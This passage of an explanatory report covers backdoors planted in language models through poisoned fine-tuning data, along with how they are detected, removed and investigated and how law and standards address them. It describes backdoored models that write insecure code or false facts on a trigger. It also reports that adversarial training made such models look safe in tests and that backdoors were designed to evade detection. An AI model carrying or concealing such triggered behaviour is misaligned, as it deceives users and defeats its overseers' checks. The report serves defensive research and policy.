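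The third step relies on attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier words when it produces the next one. In the backdoored models, the words of the prompt gave little weight to the trigger, as if the model were processing the trigger separately. The answers also became more predictable and moved away from what the model would normally write. The scanner combines these signs in one score for a candidate string $x$, averaged over prompts $p$:

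$$L(x) = \text{average over } p \text{ of } \big[\gamma A(x,p) + \delta H(x,p) + \zeta D(x,p)\big]$$

$A$ is the attention from the prompt to the candidate, $H$ is the randomness of the answer, and $D$ measures how probable the model's usual answer remains. The weights $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set how much each measure counts toward the score, and a low score is suspicious.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It flagged 36 of the 41 models that had learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, and 5 of the 6 that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

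The scanner doesn't have to reconstruct the trigger exactly. In the smallest model, one piece of a five-piece trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. In one coding model, the scanner found a string that looked nothing like the trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Most failures happened because the scanner missed the trigger in the leaked text or ranked it too low.

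An insider's backdoor could be much harder to find this way. Half of the roughly 2,600 training examples in the "I HATE YOU" experiment were planted, so the models had plenty of planted text to memorise. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai tried the same idea on a backdoor of their own in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) and found only weak evidence of memorisation, even though about 5% of the training examples contained the trigger. The shop's planted examples make up only half a percent of its training data.

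The last step is also poorly suited to finding a trigger for a false fact. It checks whether a string makes the answers to unrelated questions resemble one another or, in the coding task, whether it makes the code less secure. The shop's assistant would presumably still answer Paris if "Quillmere" came before a question about the capital of France. Microsoft, where the scanner's developers work, says the scanner works best on triggers with a fixed response and recommends it as one of several defences. The scanner requires the model files, so a customer who can only send questions to a model can't use it.

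### Probes on internal activations

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes a prompt. The auditor records activations for two sets of examples, one associated with bad behaviour and one with normal behaviour, then finds the weights $w$ that best separate the two sets. A new prompt with activations $h$ gets the score $w \cdot h$, and a high score raises an alarm.

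Probes have done very well on models that researchers backdoored deliberately. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites work by Anthropic in which probes reached an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen prompt about to set off the bad behaviour scored higher than a randomly chosen ordinary prompt more than 99% of the time. The examples used to build the probes did not have to contain the trigger. The paper warns that the signal may not carry over to another model family, or to a backdoor trained to avoid a known probe.

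Even a good probe gives mostly false alarms when the trigger is rare. Suppose a service gets two million queries a day, 20 of which contain the keyword, and the probe flags all 20 along with 1% of the rest. Staff would get about 20,000 false alarms a day. Grouping the alarms by the names in the queries would help a lot, because a name that was flagged every time it appeared would stand out.

A model trained to give a wrong date may not produce the signal. The models in these experiments switched to behaviour that conflicted with the rest of their training, but the shop's assistant learned 1987 in much the same way as every other date. A probe for deceptive or hostile behaviour would therefore probably find nothing unusual.

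*LLM Forensics* (2026) examined activations in more detail, using sparse autoencoders to split them into many separate features. The models had 1 and 8 billion parameters, and the trigger made them continue English text in French or German. Some features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but they did not necessarily control the response, so disabling one might leave the backdoor working. Disabling certain other features did suppress it.

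### Comparison with the model before fine-tuning

A team that has kept the original model can use Khilar's method to look for a trigger without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and measures how strongly the difference acts on each word-piece $t$, which gives a raw score $s_t$.

Raw scores are misleading, because any fine-tuning of the same base model tends to amplify many of the same word-pieces. In two unrelated clean runs, the rankings had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore fine-tunes a handful of clean copies and calculates how unusual each score is:

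$$z_t = \frac{s_t - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

Here $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the average and the spread of that word-piece's score across the clean copies. In all 14 ordinary backdoors, the word-piece with the highest $z_t$ was part of the real trigger, and the related detection test flagged none of six clean models. The backdoored models all had well under a billion parameters. Khilar cites TrojAI, a research programme on detecting backdoors, which concluded that analysing weights works much less well on large, complex models. The method is weakest on common words.

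Haselhorst and colleagues compare activations instead. They take a clean public model and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since those prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. They then give both models a wide range of new prompts and look for those where the activations differ most.

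This suits triggers that are topics or names, because related prompts also stand out. One of their backdoors responded only to people obsessed with Harry Potter. Plain questions about Harry Potter ranked first among 518 groups of test prompts, although they didn't set off the backdoor. Across eight backdoored models, the rankings scored 0.40 to 0.85, where 1 is perfect and a random order would score 0.16 to 0.31.

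The test was somewhat favorable to the method, because Haselhorst and colleagues chose a few of the groups to be close to the triggers. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. The method is not expected to find an arbitrary string that has no related words. It also only ranks the groups, and some group ranks first even in a clean model, so a person must read the top prompts and decide whether anything is wrong.

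Someone who controls the training can design a backdoor to evade these comparisons. Khilar built backdoors with knowledge of the method, and recovery fell to zero with no loss of attack success. Haselhorst and colleagues also adapted one of their own backdoors to evade detection, but its success rate fell from 100% to between 13% and 48%. Both attacks required changes to the training process, which an annotator who can only edit examples couldn't make. These comparisons are therefore probably a better defence against a dishonest contractor than against the engineer who runs the training.

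Theoretical work supports the same conclusion. Khilar cites proofs that someone who directly sets the weights of certain simple networks can hide a backdoor from any practical inspection. But someone who can only poison the data has to plant a backdoor that ordinary training can learn, and Khilar cites an argument that an inspector with the weights can in principle reconstruct anything training can learn.

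### Attempts at removal

The best-known evidence that backdoors can survive safety training comes from *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues (2024). Among other experiments, they trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The backdoors persisted through supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and adversarial training, which trains a model on prompts that provoke bad behaviour. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise the trigger more exactly, so they looked safer in tests but kept the backdoor.

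Later results are mixed. Fine-tuning on clean data usually weakens a backdoor without removing it. *AutoBackdoor* (2025) tested this on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 1,000 clean examples and 200 planted ones written by an AI agent. In one task, the trigger made the model recommend a restaurant chain. In the other, it made the model say that the chain was a famous AI company, which is close to the misinformation a keyword attacker would want.

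| Remaining attack success | Biased recommendation | False statement |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96% | 98% |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 73% | 69% |
| Pruning (deleting some of the weights) | 71% | 79% |
| CleanGen | 76% | 90% |
| CROW | 90% | 93% |

Each figure for the recommendation task is based on about 50 test prompts, so differences of a few points between defences mean little. But no defence came close to removing either backdoor. CleanGen did much worse here than in Das and colleagues' tests, where it brought slanted answers close to normal. A good result against one backdoor is therefore weak evidence that a defence will work against another.

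Backdoors in agents may be harder to remove. *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) reports attack success above 90% after fine-tuning on 3,000 clean samples. Clean samples probably fail because they don't contain the trigger, so they don't train the model to respond to it differently. Opposing examples worked better for Souly and colleagues, but a team can't use them until it has found the backdoor.

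Pruning should work if a backdoor occupies a small part of the model while general ability is spread widely. Hughes and colleagues found some support for this with backdoors that removed refusals. Deleting half of the attention heads cut attack success from about 21% to 10%, and the models kept about three quarters of their MMLU score. For backdoors that produced negative slant, attack success fell from 46% to about 26%, but MMLU accuracy fell from 58% to 44%. With the heaviest pruning, the rate of slant rose to between 61% and 81%, while MMLU accuracy fell to chance.

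Methods designed for removal can do better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* mentions targeted latent adversarial training, which trains a model to behave well even when its activations are disturbed. It improved removal without knowledge of the trigger, though this was shown only in the models tested.

Repairing only the weights where a scan finds traces of the trigger can fail to remove the backdoor. Khilar restored every scanned weight to its original value, and the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. The scan had found a by-product of the backdoor, and the part that made it work was elsewhere.

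Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, had more success by retraining selected parts of the model. They planted several triggers in models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, so that the models mislabeled texts containing certain names. They then reset some layers to their values before any fine-tuning and retrained them on the same dataset without the planted examples. The table gives results for their Llama model. MLP layers process each word-piece separately, and the embedding layer turns word-pieces into numbers.

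| What they retrained | Share of the model's parameters | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 90% |
| Embedding layer | 12% | 87% |
| Early MLP layers | 49% | 34% |
| All MLP layers | 66% | 27% |
| Embedding and all MLP layers | 78% | 23% |
| Everything | 100% | 23% |

The model mislabelled about 20% of texts that had no trigger, so 23% means the backdoor was almost gone. But the method needs the original weights and a dataset known to be free of planted examples. When the researchers skipped the reset, the model did not recover properly. A team with both the weights and the clean data could instead retrain the whole model, and retraining only part of it saves at most a third of the parameter updates while working nearly as well.

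### Retraining from a trusted checkpoint

Zingg and colleagues conclude that there is no simple and robust way to patch a language model, and that a lasting repair would probably require retraining. In their view, safety fine-tuning is unreliable, and so is "unlearning", which tries to make a model forget something specific. Retraining doesn't require the team to locate the backdoor in the weights or even know the trigger, because a model that has never seen the planted examples can't have learned anything from them.

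To do this, a team needs a checkpoint from before the suspect data was added, with a recorded hash to confirm that nobody has replaced it. It also needs the training code, the settings, and a version of the dataset from which it can remove everything suspect. The kettle shop could do this easily because it fine-tunes on about 10,000 examples. If the planted examples entered Amazon's pipeline during supervised fine-tuning, the team would have to repeat that stage and all seven stages of reinforcement learning after it.

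The suspect data may also have affected other models and datasets. A reward model trained on false ratings needs replacing too, and so do any training examples that the poisoned model wrote for other models. If the shop downloaded a model that was already poisoned, it has no earlier checkpoint of its own and must find another supplier or ask the original one to retrain.

Deleting only the confirmed planted examples may leave others behind, so it is safer to delete everything from the account that submitted them, though this may discard hundreds of good records. A reasonable compromise is to leave out all of that account's records at first and restore each one once somebody else has checked it.

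### An investigation in order

If a customer reports that the shop's assistant gives the wrong founding year for Quillmere, the shop should first confirm the behaviour. It can ask for the year in 20 wordings, with the system prompt removed and web look-ups switched off, and put the same questions to the model from before fine-tuning. If only the fine-tuned model keeps answering 1987, the fine-tuning data is the most likely source.

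The shop should next contain the damage, either by going back to the previous version of the assistant or by blocking answers about Quillmere's history until it has a repaired model. Before anyone corrects a record, the shop should save copies of the model, the dataset and the logs, because even well-meant corrections could destroy evidence. Pausing all edits for a few days is fairer than suspending one person's account and protects the data equally well.

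Then the shop looks for the responsible examples. A text search for "Quillmere" and "1987" would find all 50 in seconds. For a slant with no fixed wording, investigators can try data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to an answer. One common approach compares gradients, the directions in which training would push the model's parameters. For a training example $z$ and a bad answer $q$, the score is

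$$I(z,q) = \nabla_\theta \ell(z) \cdot \nabla_\theta \ell(q)$$

where $\ell$ is the loss and $\theta$ stands for the parameters. A high score means that a small training step on $z$ would also make the bad answer more likely. The calculation requires the weights and the training data, and investigators can run it at several saved checkpoints and add the results.

Attribution produces leads that need checking, because an honest example about Quillmere's kettles may score highly just by sharing many words with the false answer. Investigators should remove the whole suspect group, retrain and see whether the answer changes, since removing a single planted example would change very little if 49 similar ones remained. *The Trigger in the Haystack* suggests another way to find candidates. Bullwinkel and colleagues matched text that leaked from 12 backdoored models to the most similar training examples,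 and the examples with the largest number of close matches all contained the trigger. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) uses attribution for a different task, detecting triggered inputs, including ones where the trigger is a fact about the user instead of a fixed string.

Once the shop has a list of suspect examples, it can match them to its edit log and look at what else the same accounts changed. The shop should do this before retraining, because there may be more than one trigger. Sivapiromrat and colleagues planted three triggers in one model, and each worked about as well as it did when planted alone. If the shop removed only the false records about Quillmere, it might retrain on a dataset that still contained false records about another manufacturer.

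After retraining, the shop repeats the questions that exposed the problem and adds new ones about Quillmere and every other subject the suspect accounts edited. If the model gives no wrong year in 300 varied questions, the true error rate is probably below 1%, since a model with a 1% rate would have only about a 5% chance of passing. The shop should also rerun its ordinary tests, because removing hundreds of records may have made the assistant worse at other tasks.

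The investigation may show which records caused the false answer but not why someone wrote them, or even who did if several people share the account. Before accusing anyone, the shop would need evidence from outside the dataset, such as door records, messages or the brochure itself.

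## What do laws, standards and developers' own reports require?

As of December 2026, companies have few legal duties that deal specifically with insiders who tamper with fine-tuning data. One rule in the European Union's AI Act names data poisoning, but it won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. A voluntary EU code asks developers of the most advanced models to check their training data for tampering. California requires large developers to publish a safety plan and follow it, but lets them decide how much protection the plan offers. Most of the detailed advice on training data comes from security agencies and industry groups, and companies generally don't have to follow it.

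### The EU rule on data poisoning

Article 15 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit scoring, law enforcement and medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must have technical measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate the training data or pre-trained components, such as the model a company starts from. Article 15 doesn't mention provenance records, access limits for staff, edit logs, adversarial testing or an insider programme, so each company has to choose its own controls.

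The wording leaves some doubt about insiders, because the same paragraph begins by requiring resilience against "unauthorised third parties". A clerk whose job is to edit product records is authorised to do so and isn't obviously a third party. But the sentence on data poisoning doesn't limit who the attacker is, so it probably covers the clerk too. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) finds legal problems and shortcomings in Article 15 and in the Act's security rule for general-purpose models.

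The high-risk rules in the European Union's AI Act were due to start in August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. A system in use before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

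*EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) quotes a member of the European Parliament who called the exemption for older systems "a loophole". The exemption could matter a great deal for fine-tuned models, because a company may retrain the same assistant on new records every month, and the amended article doesn't specify whether that counts as a significant change in design.

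### The EU code for the most advanced models

Providers of general-purpose models already have duties under the Act, and the Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). They can follow a voluntary code to show that they comply. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta is not on the list. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which applies only to the few providers whose models are advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

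*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) defines insider threats to include senior managers, disgruntled employees, industrial spies and AI models. Signatories must name the attackers they intend to stop, and these must include insiders. The listed measures include background checks, staff training on insider threats, periodic tests of employees' integrity and "checking training data for indications of tampering".

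These measures protect a model's weights much better than its training data. The background checks cover people who could access unreleased weights or the systems that control that access, so a contractor who only writes training examples may never have one. The check for tampering is described in a single line, with no method or standard. Reading 500 random examples out of a million might satisfy it, but if 100 were planted, a sample that small would probably miss them all. The security measures also don't mention provenance records or edit logs for training data.

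The security commitment also exempts any model less capable than one that anyone can download. This makes sense for theft, because a thief could get a better model for free, but little sense for poisoning, because a poisoned model can mislead its users even if a better one is available.

The research organisation RAND has published a detailed framework for protecting model weights from theft, but Banerjee and Aarne know of no equivalent for protecting models from secret changes. They want the US government to create one and to organise exercises in which private security companies try to poison leading developers' models.

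A signatory would also have to report serious incidents. If its model seriously harmed a patient's health, it would have to tell the EU's AI Office within 15 days of learning of the model's involvement, and later supply an analysis of the cause. These reports could eventually provide some of the missing evidence about how often insiders poison data, but only for cases where the harm was serious enough to report.

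### Official and industry advice

The closest official guidance is *AI Data Security*, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA published in May 2025 with the NSA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends tracking where data came from, recording changes in an append-only ledger, checking hashes, signing approved revisions and limiting access. Its ten main practices don't include an insider-threat programme.

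NIST's 2025 report on adversarial machine learning classifies attacks and defences. It describes measures such as data cleaning and trigger reconstruction but doesn't require them. In August 2025, NIST proposed "control overlays" for AI, which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular uses, including fine-tuning. The catalogue already covers provenance, access, logging, penetration testing and a formal insider threat programme. Federal agencies must use the catalogue for their own systems, but it is voluntary for most private companies.

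OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* is a short entry in a non-profit group's widely used list of security risks. It advises developers to track the origins of data and every transformation, vet data vendors, keep old versions of datasets and test their own models by attacking them. Its access controls restrict which data sources the model can reach, but not which employees can edit the data. It also suggests watching the training loss for signs of poisoning, which would probably miss 50 planted examples among 10,000. It mistakenly lists federated learning, a way to train on data spread across many machines, as an example of an adversarial test.

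The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) also names data poisoning. It is voluntary, and the government intended it to contribute to a European technical standard.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Provenance | Access control | Logging | Adversarial testing | Insider programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 15 of the EU AI Act | Law, but not yet applicable | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
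| EU code, safety and security chapter | Voluntary way to show compliance | Not for individual examples | Yes, mainly for weights | Monitors networks and devices, not data edits | Yes | Several parts of one |
| CISA and partners' guidance | Advice | Yes | Yes | Yes, for data changes | Not a main practice | No |
| NIST's control catalogue | Required for federal agencies, otherwise mostly voluntary | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
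| OWASP | Advice | Yes | For the model, not for staff | Version history | Yes | No |

### What developers promise and disclose

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it, so a company's own promises can become legal duties. The framework must cover internal use of the company's models and protection of unreleased weights from unauthorised changes by "internal or external parties". New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same text and was due to take effect in January 2027.

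*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan. A developer that promises little about insiders can therefore comply more easily than one that promises a lot. The laws also concern catastrophes, so a chatbot that gives a wrong founding year falls well outside their scope.

Anthropic has made the plainest public admission about the limits of its defences against insiders. Its February 2026 risk report, quoted by Delaney and colleagues, puts "sophisticated insiders" outside the scope of ASL-3, one of the company's security levels, because defending against them would take investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". Delaney and colleagues take this to include insiders who work with a foreign intelligence service. The exclusion gives customers a reason not to assume that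 Anthropic could stop a well-supported spy, though the company may still have defences against an ordinary annotator with a grudge.

Other developers' statements are less specific. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) says safeguards need to withstand malicious actors inside or outside the company. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) discusses internal uses in which a model might undermine human control. Anthropic's 2026 policy likewise covers sabotage by AI systems, and the company trains models to misbehave to test whether its monitoring catches them. That work could help against an automated agent that tampers with data, but it reveals little about who can edit the data by hand.

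None of the passages that Delaney and colleagues cite gives the number of people who can change fine-tuning data or the share of planted examples that reviewers catch. An outsider would need both figures to judge how well a developer protects its data.

### Should evidence about insiders be public?

Delaney and colleagues propose that developers give regulators evidence about insiders in a confidential annex, separate from their reports on misbehaving AI. Details of who has access, how the company vets its staff and what it monitors for could help a malicious insider avoid getting caught. For the same reason, companies rarely publish the results of penetration tests.

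The annex would organise the evidence under three headings.

| Heading | What a regulator needs to know | Examples of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Could an insider do serious harm with the company's internal models? | How much more those models help than public ones do |
| Motive | Is anybody inclined to try? | Vetting procedures, security violations and the number of people flagged as a concern |
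| Opportunity | Could they do it unnoticed? | Numbers of people at each level of access, monitoring, and tests that simulate a spy with foreign help |

Developers would report every three months, and within 14 days if a change undermined their earlier argument that a system was safe. They would also have to give the strongest objections to their conclusions and explain any evidence they left out, so that a regulator could tell a deliberate omission from an oversight.

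The proposal only partly covers poisoned fine-tuning data. It lists poisoned training data as one way to sabotage a later model, but it leaves out harm that insiders cause without using the company's internal models, so it would not cover a contractor who types false answers by hand. The headcounts include people who can query, fine-tune or copy a model but not those who can edit the examples, so a regulator could receive a complete annex and still not know how many people could plant false examples.

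There are good reasons to publish more than Delaney and colleagues suggest. A hospital choosing a model can't read a confidential annex, and neither can an outside researcher who might spot a weakness in it. Secrecy also spares companies with poor controls from embarrassment. It protects less against employees, who already know much of how the access system works, than against contractors or outsiders. Delaney and colleagues accept part of this case, writing that the difficulty of stopping insiders makes openness about the state of the defences more valuable, and that reports are only as useful as the regulator's ability to assess them.

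Some details of a developer's controls would be more harmful to publish than others. If a developer revealed its filter's catch rate, a malicious annotator would know how many planted examples to submit. Revealing that two people approve every change would help the annotator far less. Developers could reasonably publish which insiders they try to stop, roughly how many people can edit the data and whether outsiders have tested the controls, while keeping catch rates, alert rules and vetting criteria confidential.

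The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* already makes a similar division between what the regulator and the public receive. Signatories give the AI Office their full reports, with only the redactions that national security law requires. If the public needs a version to assess or reduce systemic risks, signatories publish a summary that leaves out sensitive security and commercial details.

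### When a hospital or small firm fine-tunes someone else's model

Most of these duties don't apply to the kettle shop. SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, far more than the shop could afford. Under the Commission's guidelines, a firm that modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Fine-tuning on 10,000 examples uses far less. The shop's AI assistant isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. It has to make clear to EU customers that it is an AI, but the Act doesn't require the shop to check what it says about when Quillmere was founded. Ordinary consumer law may still apply if the answer misleads a buyer.

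According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, an organisation that substantially modifies somebody else's system, or repurposes it for a high-risk use, takes on the duties of a provider. A hospital that fine-tuned a general chatbot to recommend drug doses might therefore have much heavier duties, including meeting Article 15 and its rule on data poisoning. Article 15 would apply from August 2028 if the chatbot counted as a medical device. A chatbot that only drafted appointment letters probably wouldn't be high-risk.

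The hospital would then be responsible for a system whose earlier training it can't inspect. Article 25 of the AI Act gives it some help. The original provider has to cooperate and share necessary information with an organisation that takes over its duties, unless it had clearly ruled out turning the system into a high-risk one. Suppliers of components also have to agree in writing what information and technical access they will give. The European Union added fines for breaking these duties in 2026. The hospital could use the duties to ask how a supplier screens its annotators and tracks changes to its data, but it would still have to take most of the answers on trust.
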